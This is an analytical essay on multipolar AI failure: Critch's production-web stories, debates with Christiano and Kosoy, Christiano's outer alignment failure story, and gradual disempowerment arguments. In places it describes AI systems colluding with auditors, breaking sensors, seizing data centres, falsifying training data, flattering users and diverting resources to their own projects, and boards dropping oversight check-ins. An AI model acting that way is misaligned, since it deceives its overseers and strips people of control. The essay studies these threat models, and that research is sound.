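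Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, gave it a more economic reading in the comments, where he writes as tkgilbert. He takes "agent-agnostic" to mean that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than particular firms do. On this reading, analysts should ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, and whether the regulated companies have captured their regulators. He thinks multipolar failure would most likely come through some form of market failure, which may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

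This is hard to reconcile with Critch's own remedy. Antitrust law usually tries to make markets more competitive, and Critch thinks competition pushes people out. By his account, breaking up a dominant AI company could make things worse, because its successors would have to compete with one another. Gilbert's new grounds would have to be something other than a lack of competition.

### Beneficial processes

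A process that continues whoever carries it out can also protect people. Critch endorses a proposal by the AI policy researcher Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for a competitive market in regulation, which might keep pace with technology better than a single agency could. He also recommends learning from "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Social scientists have studied the example of aircraft carriers, where much of the crew changes every year or so but planes keep landing safely because the routines, checks and training stay in place.

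An arms race can continue after most of its participants leave, but a protective agreement between two parties ends if either withdraws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, as a case of rivals managing a destabilising technology for a time. The treaty ended in 2002 because the United States withdrew.

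### What the variants can show

Version 1b reuses most of the text of 1a and refers back to it for the later events. The endings match because Critch did not change them, so the match is not evidence that the outcome is robust.

The variants show that the argument does not depend on management being automated before engineering, or on banks falling behind in one particular way, so finding one of those details unlikely does not refute it. But every version assumes strong pressure to automate, self-sufficient firms and failed regulation, and a real test of robustness would vary those assumptions.

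One reviewer, who considered the post among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, similarly complained that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In practice, the reviewer argued, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that replaces its staff. The reviewer thought further work on the stories could resolve most of these problems. Another reader disagreed with the praise, arguing that the biggest problems come from AI systems with goals and that the post distracted from them.

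Self-driving cars offer a small real-world test. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Development continued without them, as an agent-agnostic process should. But both firms that left had serious safety failures, and the industry did not converge on their behaviour. They also had other troubles, including heavy losses, so the crashes may not have decided their exits. Still, the pressure to cut corners was real, and public anger and regulators pushed against it.

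A claimed robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is testable if it comes with a named loop and a prediction about what happens when someone interferes. Evidence against the production web would include firms that keep people in charge for many years without losing ground to competitors, or a single company or country whose refusal to take part changes what the others do. If the prediction is only that people will "eventually" lose control, no amount of delay could count against it.

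### Whether "competition" would do

For the production web, "competition" covers most of what Critch means. His new term is broader, since it also covers the flash war, which is driven by fear, and the walkers, who want to have dinner together. It also implies that removing one participant makes little difference, which is not true of all competition. This is reasonable for an industry with thousands of firms. It is less obvious for advanced AI, where a handful of companies make the leading models and one company's decision might affect the whole field.

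The concept of a RAAP is so broad that its examples, which include dinner plans, economies and nuclear deterrence, have little in common beyond their persistence. In a comment on the *Clarifications* essay, its author later concluded that the structural vocabulary mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". For most purposes, it is enough to explain a failure by bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or, often, a mixture of these. The concept is useful mainly when someone proposes to fix one company or one AI system and needs a reason to ask whether another would take its place.

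### The order in which jobs have gone

By late 2026, events had followed version 1b more closely than 1a. Coding was the first major function that AI companies largely handed over to AI, while people still did most of the managing. Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the code merged into its products in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The company's filing for its stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, but this measures volume and doesn't show that useful work grew by the same factor.

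At the time of the 80% figure, Anthropic's engineers still chose the work, reviewed the code and decided what to merge. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs just as many engineers, who move to review and supervision. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company had hired many more people because Claude made each of them more productive.

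What happened next looks more like Critch's loop. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described a "bottleneck migration problem" to Fortune (2026). Once AI wrote the code, human review became the slowest step, so Anthropic gave reviewing to a team of Claude instances. Whatever work people still do becomes the bottleneck, and therefore the next thing to automate. As an example of the speed involved, Cherny cited a programmer who used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in six days. Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year.

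The change has also spread beyond engineering. Rao said that Claude produces a monthly financial review that is 90% to 95% complete, according to TechSpot. Anthropic found that over seven months people used Claude Code less for fixing bugs and more for running software, analysing data and writing ordinary documents. Users who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge, so an intermediate level gives most of the benefit.

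None of this completes version 1b, in which software also decides what to build next. Andon Labs' struggling shop and café suggest that AI management is some way behind AI coding. Coding went first partly because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, while nobody can test a business strategy so quickly. Technology seems to have set the order, but competition would matter more in determining whether any company can stop halfway without falling behind its rivals.

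Anthropic's own account of its position supports Critch here. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the listing documents, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It also won't slow down alone, because it thinks most measures to pace development work only if the whole industry adopts them. A company inside a RAAP would reason this way, although a company seeking investors also has reason to present its plans as unavoidable. Anthropic did make one exception, which is that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals don't.

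## Whether companies run by aligned AI would still end up there

Critch's story leaves open whether its firms go wrong because of bad training or because of competition. Better alignment would be enough to prevent the failure only if bad training is the cause. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Paul Christiano pressed him on this in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and he explains his argument better in his replies than in the post.

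### What a firm that serves its owners would do

Kosoy thought the management software in the stories clearly failed to serve its users, so she saw the usual alignment problem repeated across many companies. Critch asked her to point to one decision that proved this. Christiano said the stories describe too few decisions for anyone to be sure, but he asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would want to maximize production at all.

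Christiano accepted that a steelmaker run by an AI that wants what its shareholders want would have to produce cheaply, reinvest heavily and trade with other automated firms to survive. But he argued that competition determines only how much steel the company makes, not what happens to the proceeds. An aligned AI makes steel so that its owners can have things they want, so it would eventually give them the money. If it never did, someone who valued steel as a means would have delegated to a system that values steel for its own sake, which is an alignment failure. Likewise, if farmland ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure food as it had worked to build factories, and if it saw a disaster coming that no firm wanted, it would warn the board.

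Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise their share price, and a company can do that by poisoning the town where its shareholders live or by destroying a rival whose shares they also own. An AI that faithfully maximized the share price could therefore leave the owners worse off. Christiano's argument works only if the AI serves the owners' overall interests, and a board would have to ask for such an AI.

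Critch's main reply was that firms with no purpose except acquiring more tend to beat firms whose owners also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win very slowly. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. This was generous to Critch. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the person's wealth multiplies by

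10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the share falls by only about 31%, and the person is thousands of times richer.

The result is much worse for people who spend more. Someone who reinvests half of their income keeps only about 1% of their original share, and someone who reinvests a quarter, roughly the world's savings rate in 2021, keeps about 0.1%. So preserving human values requires little sacrifice only from people who can live on a small part of what they earn. That gets easier as they get richer, since a person who spends 75% of their income today could live the same way on 7.5% of an income ten times as large. This argument also assumes that people own capital, which many don't.

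The dangerous period is therefore the beginning. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he feared that ruthless firms would pull ahead early, before anyone had agreed on rules to restrain them.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch also objected to the way Christiano used the word "aligned", as if a system either was or wasn't. Critch preferred a scale. Research can raise a system's score, he argued, but will not produce a perfect one, and treating a nearly perfect score as perfect is unsafe. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but

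0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

or about 4 divided by 10 to the 44th power. Each multiplication removes one ten-thousandth of whatever is left. Half has gone after about 6,900 steps, and after 100,000 steps less than 0.005% remains.

This calculation is correct only if every step loses the same proportion, every loss is in the same direction and nobody corrects anything. A long chain of delegation might work like that, with each AI system building a successor that is very slightly less faithful than itself. But if someone inspects the system every 100 steps and fully corrects it, its score never drops below 0.9999^100, or about 99%. If each inspection closes only half of the gap, the score settles at around 98%. If full corrections come only every 10,000 steps, the score falls to about 37% between them.

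Critch suggested that Christiano might believe in a "basin of convergence", meaning that a sufficiently well-aligned system would correct its own remaining errors without an inspector. Critch doubted that the basin was very wide. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment, but thought they made no difference here, because firms that know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care are near the bottom of any scale.

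### The board that stops checking in

In Critch's best example, a board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to inspect its decisions, and the board's comments keep those decisions close to what it wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

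An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Two firms share a market worth 10, and each gets 5 if they are equally fast. A firm that drops its check-ins while its rival keeps them takes 3 from the rival. Any firm that drops its check-ins also loses 2 through decisions its board regrets. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's result and the second is Firm B's.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
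|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 6 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 3 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping them. So A drops its own either way, and B does the same for the same reason. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 3 each when they could have had 5, even though neither AI has disobeyed its board.

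The dilemma exists only because the speed advantage, 3, is bigger than the cost of unsupervised decisions, 2. If that cost were 4, a firm that dropped its check-ins alone would get 4 instead of 5, and both boards would keep them. Alignment research can therefore leave both firms worse off. If better training cuts the cost from 4 to 2, boards that used to keep their check-ins drop them, and each firm goes from 5 to 3. Research that makes the check-ins themselves faster gives boards more reason to keep them, because it shrinks the speed advantage. Critch admitted that cheaper and faster alignment would make the trade-off less tempting, but he still thought one more researcher would do more good by working on how companies bargain.

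The numbers understate the benefits of automation because speed here only moves customers from one firm to the other. If faster decisions also created new wealth, both firms might come out ahead. The numbers also leave out the effects on everyone except the two firms. A board that counts only its own losses will drop check-ins even when doing so causes enormous harm to other people.

Christiano would not accept that the AI in this example was aligned. He considers a system that keeps its board happy from moment to moment while drifting away from what the board really wants a central case of misalignment. Another reader suggested that the two men were imagining check-ins that take different amounts of work. On this reading, the AI is only slightly off course if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, but it was never close to aligned if a check-in takes much of the effort that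 went into the original training.

In Critch's example, the AI warns the board about what it is giving up and the board accepts, so people are making the mistake. That is plausible for the first few years. But an AI that stayed honest would report the damage as it grew, and the board could bring the meetings back, though it would lose some business. For this to end in extinction, either the AI has to stop reporting honestly, which is Christiano's explanation, or nearly every board has to read the reports and carry on anyway.

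### Repeated choices and enforceable agreements

Boards would face this choice again every quarter, and that helps. Suppose each board keeps its check-ins as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other ever drops them. A board that cheats gets 6 once and then 3 in every later quarter, instead of 5 every time. Let δ be the weight a board gives to next quarter's result compared with this quarter's. Keeping the check-ins pays if

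5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Even a very impatient board would cooperate on those terms.

But a rival has to notice the cheating, and companies hold their board meetings in private. If noticing takes eight quarters, the condition becomes δ⁸ ≥ 1/3, so each board has to value next quarter at about 87% or more of this one. The threat to retaliate also works only if the rival can still compete, so it fails if a few fast quarters give the cheat a lead that nobody can close. AI developers have particular reason to worry about this, because their models help to build the next models. And repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each board expects the other to drop its check-ins, both will drop them.

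An enforceable agreement is simpler. A firm gains 1 by dropping check-ins whatever its rival does, so a fine of 2 makes keeping them the better choice. With the fine, a firm that drops them gets 4 rather than the 5 it would get by keeping them if its rival keeps them, and 1 rather than 2 if its rival drops them. Somebody has to inspect the firms and collect the fine, and every serious competitor has to be subject to it, including those in other countries. Critch called this kind of bargain "the win scenario".

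### Asking the AI systems to negotiate

Kosoy thought the firms could leave this problem to their AIs, because once each AI serves its user, people can ask the AIs to design the cooperation. She argued that even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to rewrite themselves to cooperate if they saw some small chance that the others would do the same.

The invented numbers bear her out. Imagine a program that keeps check-ins if the rival firm runs the same program and drops them otherwise. When it meets itself, its firm gets 5. When it meets a rival that always drops, its firm gets 3, the same as from dropping. If there is a probability p that the rival has adopted the program too, and the rival otherwise always drops, the expected result is

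5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p,

which beats 3 for any p above zero. The catch is that each firm has to inspect the other's software and be sure that it is the software actually in charge. Firms guard such things closely, and if the inspection cost more than 2p the program would not be worth adopting.

Other commenters made similar points. One asked why an AI chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to its board, propose a plan and start negotiating it with other companies, many of which would be trying to do the same. Another argued that systems that bargain badly should also be bad at acquiring resources, so they are unlikely to end up running the world.

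Critch didn't rule out such bargains, but he thought humanity was on course to miss them without significant progress on how AI systems bargain, including on fairness and transparency. Carl Shulman, who sided with Kosoy and Christiano, doubted that this research would help much, because smart aligned systems could do it themselves. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between humans, while they were still developing the technology. That weakens Critch's case for studying AI bargaining, but it also limits Kosoy's solution, because an AI good enough to negotiate a treaty may arrive after companies and governments have made the decisions the treaty should have covered.

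An obedient AI can also be incompetent. One commenter rewrote Critch's flash war scenario so that honest AI systems, overconfident about their grasp of strategy, persuade their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over nuclear decisions so completely and irreversibly to systems that couldn't forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might assume that a system better than them at everything else would be better at this too.

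### Simple bargains and complex ones

Critch also thought companies would reach agreements on simple goals, such as producing more, but not on complex ones, such as safeguarding human values, or on anything that reduced their output. Each deal would leave the companies slightly less aligned, and each board would endorse this change in its own company while wishing the other companies would stop.

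If one monopolist sells ore to another that makes steel, and each adds a mark-up, steel becomes so expensive that both lose sales. They can both earn more by agreeing on cheaper ore and splitting the gain. Fast AI negotiators would find many deals like this, because a contract can specify prices, tonnages and delivery dates, and both sides can check them. But nobody knows how to write a contract that requires steel production to leave family life intact.

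But Critch went further, arguing that the parts of rival societies that maximize production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano questioned this using the example of American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would lose out to one that charged for it, and charging would also benefit the United States, so he asked why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries. Critch replied that monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That explains deals that make both sides richer, but not why the two industries would unite against the people they work for.

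The claim about simple and complex goals also doesn't fit the end of his story well. People die because farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, which are all easy to measure. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer partly because they could measure them. Complexity might explain why people lose influence over what an economy is for, but the obstacle to saving the water would be that doing so would reduce output, as in the check-in dilemma.

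### Christiano's rival story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal people set in training matches what they really want.

The story starts much like the production web. Machine learning runs factories, shipping and investment, and the economic boom becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the systems by results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report good results that aren't backed by revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine.

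People fix these problems by penalizing systems when a fraud comes to light, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for a long time, and people are healthier, happier and better educated. But each fix trains the systems to avoid what people would later discover and dislike, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. Eventually machines build and defend all the sensors, and nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without relying on another machine. The machines then break the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data so that it always shows good results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

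Competition matters in Christiano's story too. At one point the United States could still shut the boom down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Christiano nevertheless attributed the failure to the machines, and when Critch asked which ones were misaligned, he answered that all of them were. Each machine looks for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight, and none aims to give people what they want. The AI watchdogs alarm or reassure people depending on how people trained them. Aligned watchdogs would have explained honestly how the sensors might fail and which policies would prevent it.

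Christiano did not expect his story to come true. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Its ending is also closer to an ordinary takeover than the ending of Critch's story, although no single machine leads it.

Honest AI would give the people in Christiano's story the warning they never got, but the board in Critch's story was warned and carried on. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought that both stories depended on failures of both coordination and alignment, and that neither story would be very plausible if people fixed either problem. Critch agreed.

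The remaining disagreement was largely about where the next researcher should work. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment themselves, because they need reliable products. Christiano answered that customers might be reasonably happy with AI that only appeared to do a good job, so market incentives might fall well short of making AI safe. He also pointed out that companies in Critch's own stories adopt less aligned software because it is more capable. Critch explained that he expected companies to want only enough reliability to serve their own stakeholders, which would be too little to protect everyone else. He estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk,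 partly because AI advisers would warn governments in time.

### AI companies try to agree

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios (*AI leaders beg*, 2026). Kosoy's proposal remains untried, because these are people bargaining, not aligned AI systems. But their position resembles the one Critch gave his boards. Each company would prefer that all of them slow down, and Anthropic says in its listing documents that it won't do so alone.

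It also bears on Christiano's question about why a chief executive wouldn't speak up. These chief executives spoke up publicly, but that was not enough to produce an agreement.

In 2021 Critch named antitrust law as one reason boards would fail to strike a bargain. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. If the companies did make one, though, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another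 on price, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Any waiver should be narrow because an agreement between two firms to keep their check-ins and an agreement to release less and charge more both reduce competition, and customers may not be able to tell them apart. In a US Chamber of Commerce discussion, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which conversations were legally safe, but it would not bind a company that preferred to carry on.

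American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. The waiting period is the kind of simple term Critch thought companies could agree on, because anyone can count the days. Deciding whether a model is "much stronger" is harder, and the company that built it will know the most about its abilities.

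## Why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need

Critch and his critics disagreed about what firms would do under competition. Kulveit and colleagues start further back and ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do now. They answer with six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
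2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI reduces that need, both kinds of influence weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
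6. If they go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The prediction of drift depends on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need human work and thought. If laws, habits or moral beliefs matter more, society could stop needing workers and change less than predicted. The prediction also depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. The claim about bad rewards needs neither assumption. A social network that earns more from angry users could use better AI to make them angrier even if every job still required a person.

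One system's influence on another can spread problems but can't start them. Tom Davidson, the most detailed critic of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why systems that begin in good shape wouldn't keep one another that way. The paper's final claim depends on most of its earlier ones, and also on the change being irreversible and the loss of influence being a catastrophe in itself.

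### Why the café serves you

Someone who wants a coffee can get one in almost any town, because growers, shippers, roasters and cafés all earn money by supplying it. They need the customer's money, whether or not they care about the customer, and most people get their money by working. So businesses serve coffee drinkers largely because employers elsewhere need them as nurses, drivers or accountants.

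Choosing one café over another is an example of explicit alignment, because customers are steering the economy on purpose. Implicit alignment comes from the economy's need for people's labour, and includes the influence workers have on a system from inside, as when an accountant refuses to sign false books. Explicit influence depends partly on implicit influence. If nobody needs a customer's work and the customer has no other income, their taste in coffee no longer influences the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because no one has ever seen a society without it.

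People also buy things with savings, shares and pensions, and much of the economic dispute is about whether these could replace wages. Governments depend on people too, for taxes and soldiers. Cultures that ruin the people who practise them have tended to die out with those people.

People could lose implicit influence before they lose their jobs. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous AI agents. If a team mostly passes on what its assistant produces, the work may no longer reflect human values even though a person's name is on it. Such teams could still outcompete others by working faster. Employment figures would then overstate how much influence people have.

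### Richer, with less of a say

Relative disempowerment means people stay well off but lose their share of influence, while absolute disempowerment means they can no longer secure even basic needs.

Suppose an economy's total income is 100 and all of it goes to people. Total income then grows to 5,000 while people's share falls to 4%. They receive 200, twice as much as before, but the other 96% of spending now determines most of what the economy makes. Many people would happily accept this relative disempowerment.

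Whether disempowerment remains only relative depends on prices. Films and clothes might become almost free, but machines also use land and energy, which could become more expensive. If the price of farmland rose fivefold, someone whose income had doubled could buy only two-fifths as much of it as before. People could therefore go from relative to absolute disempowerment while their incomes were still rising.

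Matthew Barnett objected in 2024 that the word "disempowerment" covers both a world where people receive under 1% of income but live very well and a world where they are treated badly. He was commenting on a forum post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Kulveit and colleagues separate the two cases but still count the comfortable one as a serious harm, because humanity would lose the chance to decide what it becomes.

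### How this differs from the production web, and from collapse

Critch's production web consists of firms. Kulveit and colleagues give culture and the state as much weight as firms, and they ask what has restrained competition up to now. Firms also competed hard in 1950, but they needed workers and customers to win, which limited how far competition could push people out. Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of that limit as the main cause of disempowerment, whereas in version 1a of Critch's story it is one event among many, occurring when the staff retire.

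This argument also avoids the puzzle of what Critch's firms want, because it requires only that firms no longer gain by serving people. The catastrophe it describes doesn't require human extinction or the depletion of oxygen, so facts about farmland do little to refute the argument.

A year earlier, Kasirzadeh (2024) had proposed an "accumulative" account of existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In this account, smaller harms from AI weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and offers it as an alternative to the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Her illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated video has wrecked public debate, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated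 nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit's group describes they may work better than ever but no longer serve human purposes. More frequent crises would be a warning sign of Kasirzadeh's scenario, while gradual disempowerment could happen alongside fewer power cuts and faster courts. Backup systems and better security would help against the collapse she describes, but would do little for people whose institutions run smoothly without their involvement.

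### Does being needed protect people?

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. On his account, democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress, since countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies.

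Being needed can't fully explain why institutions serve people, because slaveholders needed slaves. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, wages rose in England and serfdom faded, while in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually tied peasants more firmly to the land. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse, leave or fight. Duvenaud's sentence is still true in a weak sense, because a slaveholder loses something when a slave dies, but "only so bad" can still include terrible lives.

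The most useful evidence for the premise would come from places where the need for people changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions, such as the discovery of oil. *Position* (2026), an argument for taxing the use of AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil, and adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free health care and many have state jobs. But those citizens have little say over the government, so they look like a case of relative disempowerment. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in both countries, yet they have far fewer rights than the citizens, whose work the economy could more easily do without. This is hard to explain if institutions treat people well because they need them.

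There is quite a lot of evidence against the premise that institutions serve people because they need them. States have protected people with no economic or military leverage for long periods and at their own expense. Rich countries support people with severe lifelong disabilities who will never work or fight. For decades in the nineteenth century, Britain spent money and sailors' lives suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, from which it had profited, although the Africans it was protecting had no vote in London. Historians still argue over how much self-interest lay behind the policy.

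Kulveit and colleagues could answer that in each case the protectors had power of their own, as voters, taxpayers or relatives. If AI took leverage away from everyone, no human would be left to do the protecting. This is a good answer, but it changes the premise to the claim that the weak need someone powerful who cares about them, and a well-aligned AI system might fill that role. No historical case can settle the question, because no society has ever stopped needing nearly all its people at once.

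### The demand for a concrete story

Unlike Critch, Kulveit and colleagues mostly argued without stories. When they posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter accepted that society's concern for people depends partly on their labour, but could not see how everyone would lose power. The commenter argued that shareholders would own the automated companies and collect the profits. And if people were starving while the state put up gold statues to AI, a politician could win by promising to end this. The commenter asked for a story, even a caricature, that was plausible at each step and ended with AI systems in control instead of shareholders or dictators.

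The commenter also thought that three features of today's world made the outcome unlikely: developers can probably prevent outrageous lying by their AI if they want to, nobody will give AI systems strong property rights before being fairly sure they are aligned, and there is no all-out world war. One of the authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these failing completely, because ruthless optimization does a great deal of harm without outright lies. The author expected the barrier against AI rights to fail first, but did not supply the story.

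Davidson wrote his own scenario to test the argument at its strongest. In it, about 20 companies make frontier AI, in blocs that include the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms turn it into products. The AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. They do their jobs well and spend some of the resources they control on things no human values.

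People use AI despite its drawbacks because it is profitable, and then adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. They say that an AI has as much right to its projects as anyone, or that nobody can worry about what happens in 20 years. They come to prefer AI that doesn't tell them how much they are losing. Sellers respond with products that flatter users and are subtly addictive, and governments repeat whatever arguments justify deploying AI faster. Those who object either use less AI and fall behind, or start using it and gradually change their minds.

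Some invented numbers show why this might tempt people. Suppose fully aligned AI makes its owner's capital grow by 5% a year. Misaligned AI achieves 9%, but diverts two points of that to projects of its own, which also grow at 9%. The owner keeps 7%, so after 50 years an initial 100 has become about 2,900 instead of about 1,150. The misaligned system was the better investment. But the AI's projects are now worth about 4,500, and the owner's share of the total is

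(1.07/1.09)^50 ≈ 40%.

After 250 years it would be about 1%.

The example works only if the AI can keep what it diverts, which comes close to the property rights that the LessWrong commenter thought nobody would grant. It also fails if someone builds an aligned system that earns 9%, because every owner would switch to it. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the story, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. AI may therefore not stay partly aligned, although he allows that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable.

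In the story, people at the top could see some of this coming and still fail to stop it. Hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree, and since none of them expects to die, they have little selfish reason to act. Countries can't verify one another's AI because, like rival firms, they won't let others inspect their code and training data. The story ends with people alive but almost all resources going to things of no value to them.

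Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change that much only because an older generation dies off, which he did not expect to happen here, and he thought fewer people would hold power, making agreement easier. He also considered a version in which alignment is solved, but companies don't sell truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and truthful AI makes the companies look bad. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. Still, he thought AI would have to be truthful wherever people can check it, that this might make it more truthful elsewhere, and that employees would want truthful models for themselves. He guessed that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

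Kulveit replied that this depends on what "solved" means. He thought everyone could still lose power if aligned AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He agreed that they would not if it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thought even the first, weaker standard would remove most of the danger. Another author described how people could lose power without misalignment. A leader accepts a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which AI takes over the leader's domain and does as it pleases. Rivals then have to make similar bargains to keep up. This is the closest any author came to a concrete story in these exchanges, and it relies on leaders who care little about what happens after them.

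### Whether handing over control is a loss

Davidson doubts that people should mind giving up decisions to capable, aligned AI. He describes humans as "Selfish, close-minded, incompetent" and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He argues that an aligned system could get people more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake.

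Kulveit responded by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If the American government's systems serve the state in general, its officials end up approving decisions that none of them really makes. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. That is a reasonable hope if those purposes are good and clear, but most constitutions leave a lot open.

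Some handovers are harmless because people can undo them. Airline passengers, for example, let a pilot fly the plane but can choose another airline next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether people can still take back in practice what they have delegated, whatever their formal rights. An organization may keep its legal authority and its off switch but lose the staff who knew how to do the work. Retained expertise, independent backup systems and rehearsed switch-overs make it easier to stop using AI. Davidson and Kulveit have some common ground here, since people could delegate a great deal if they kept the means to reverse it. But those means cost money, and a firm under competitive pressure would be tempted to drop them.

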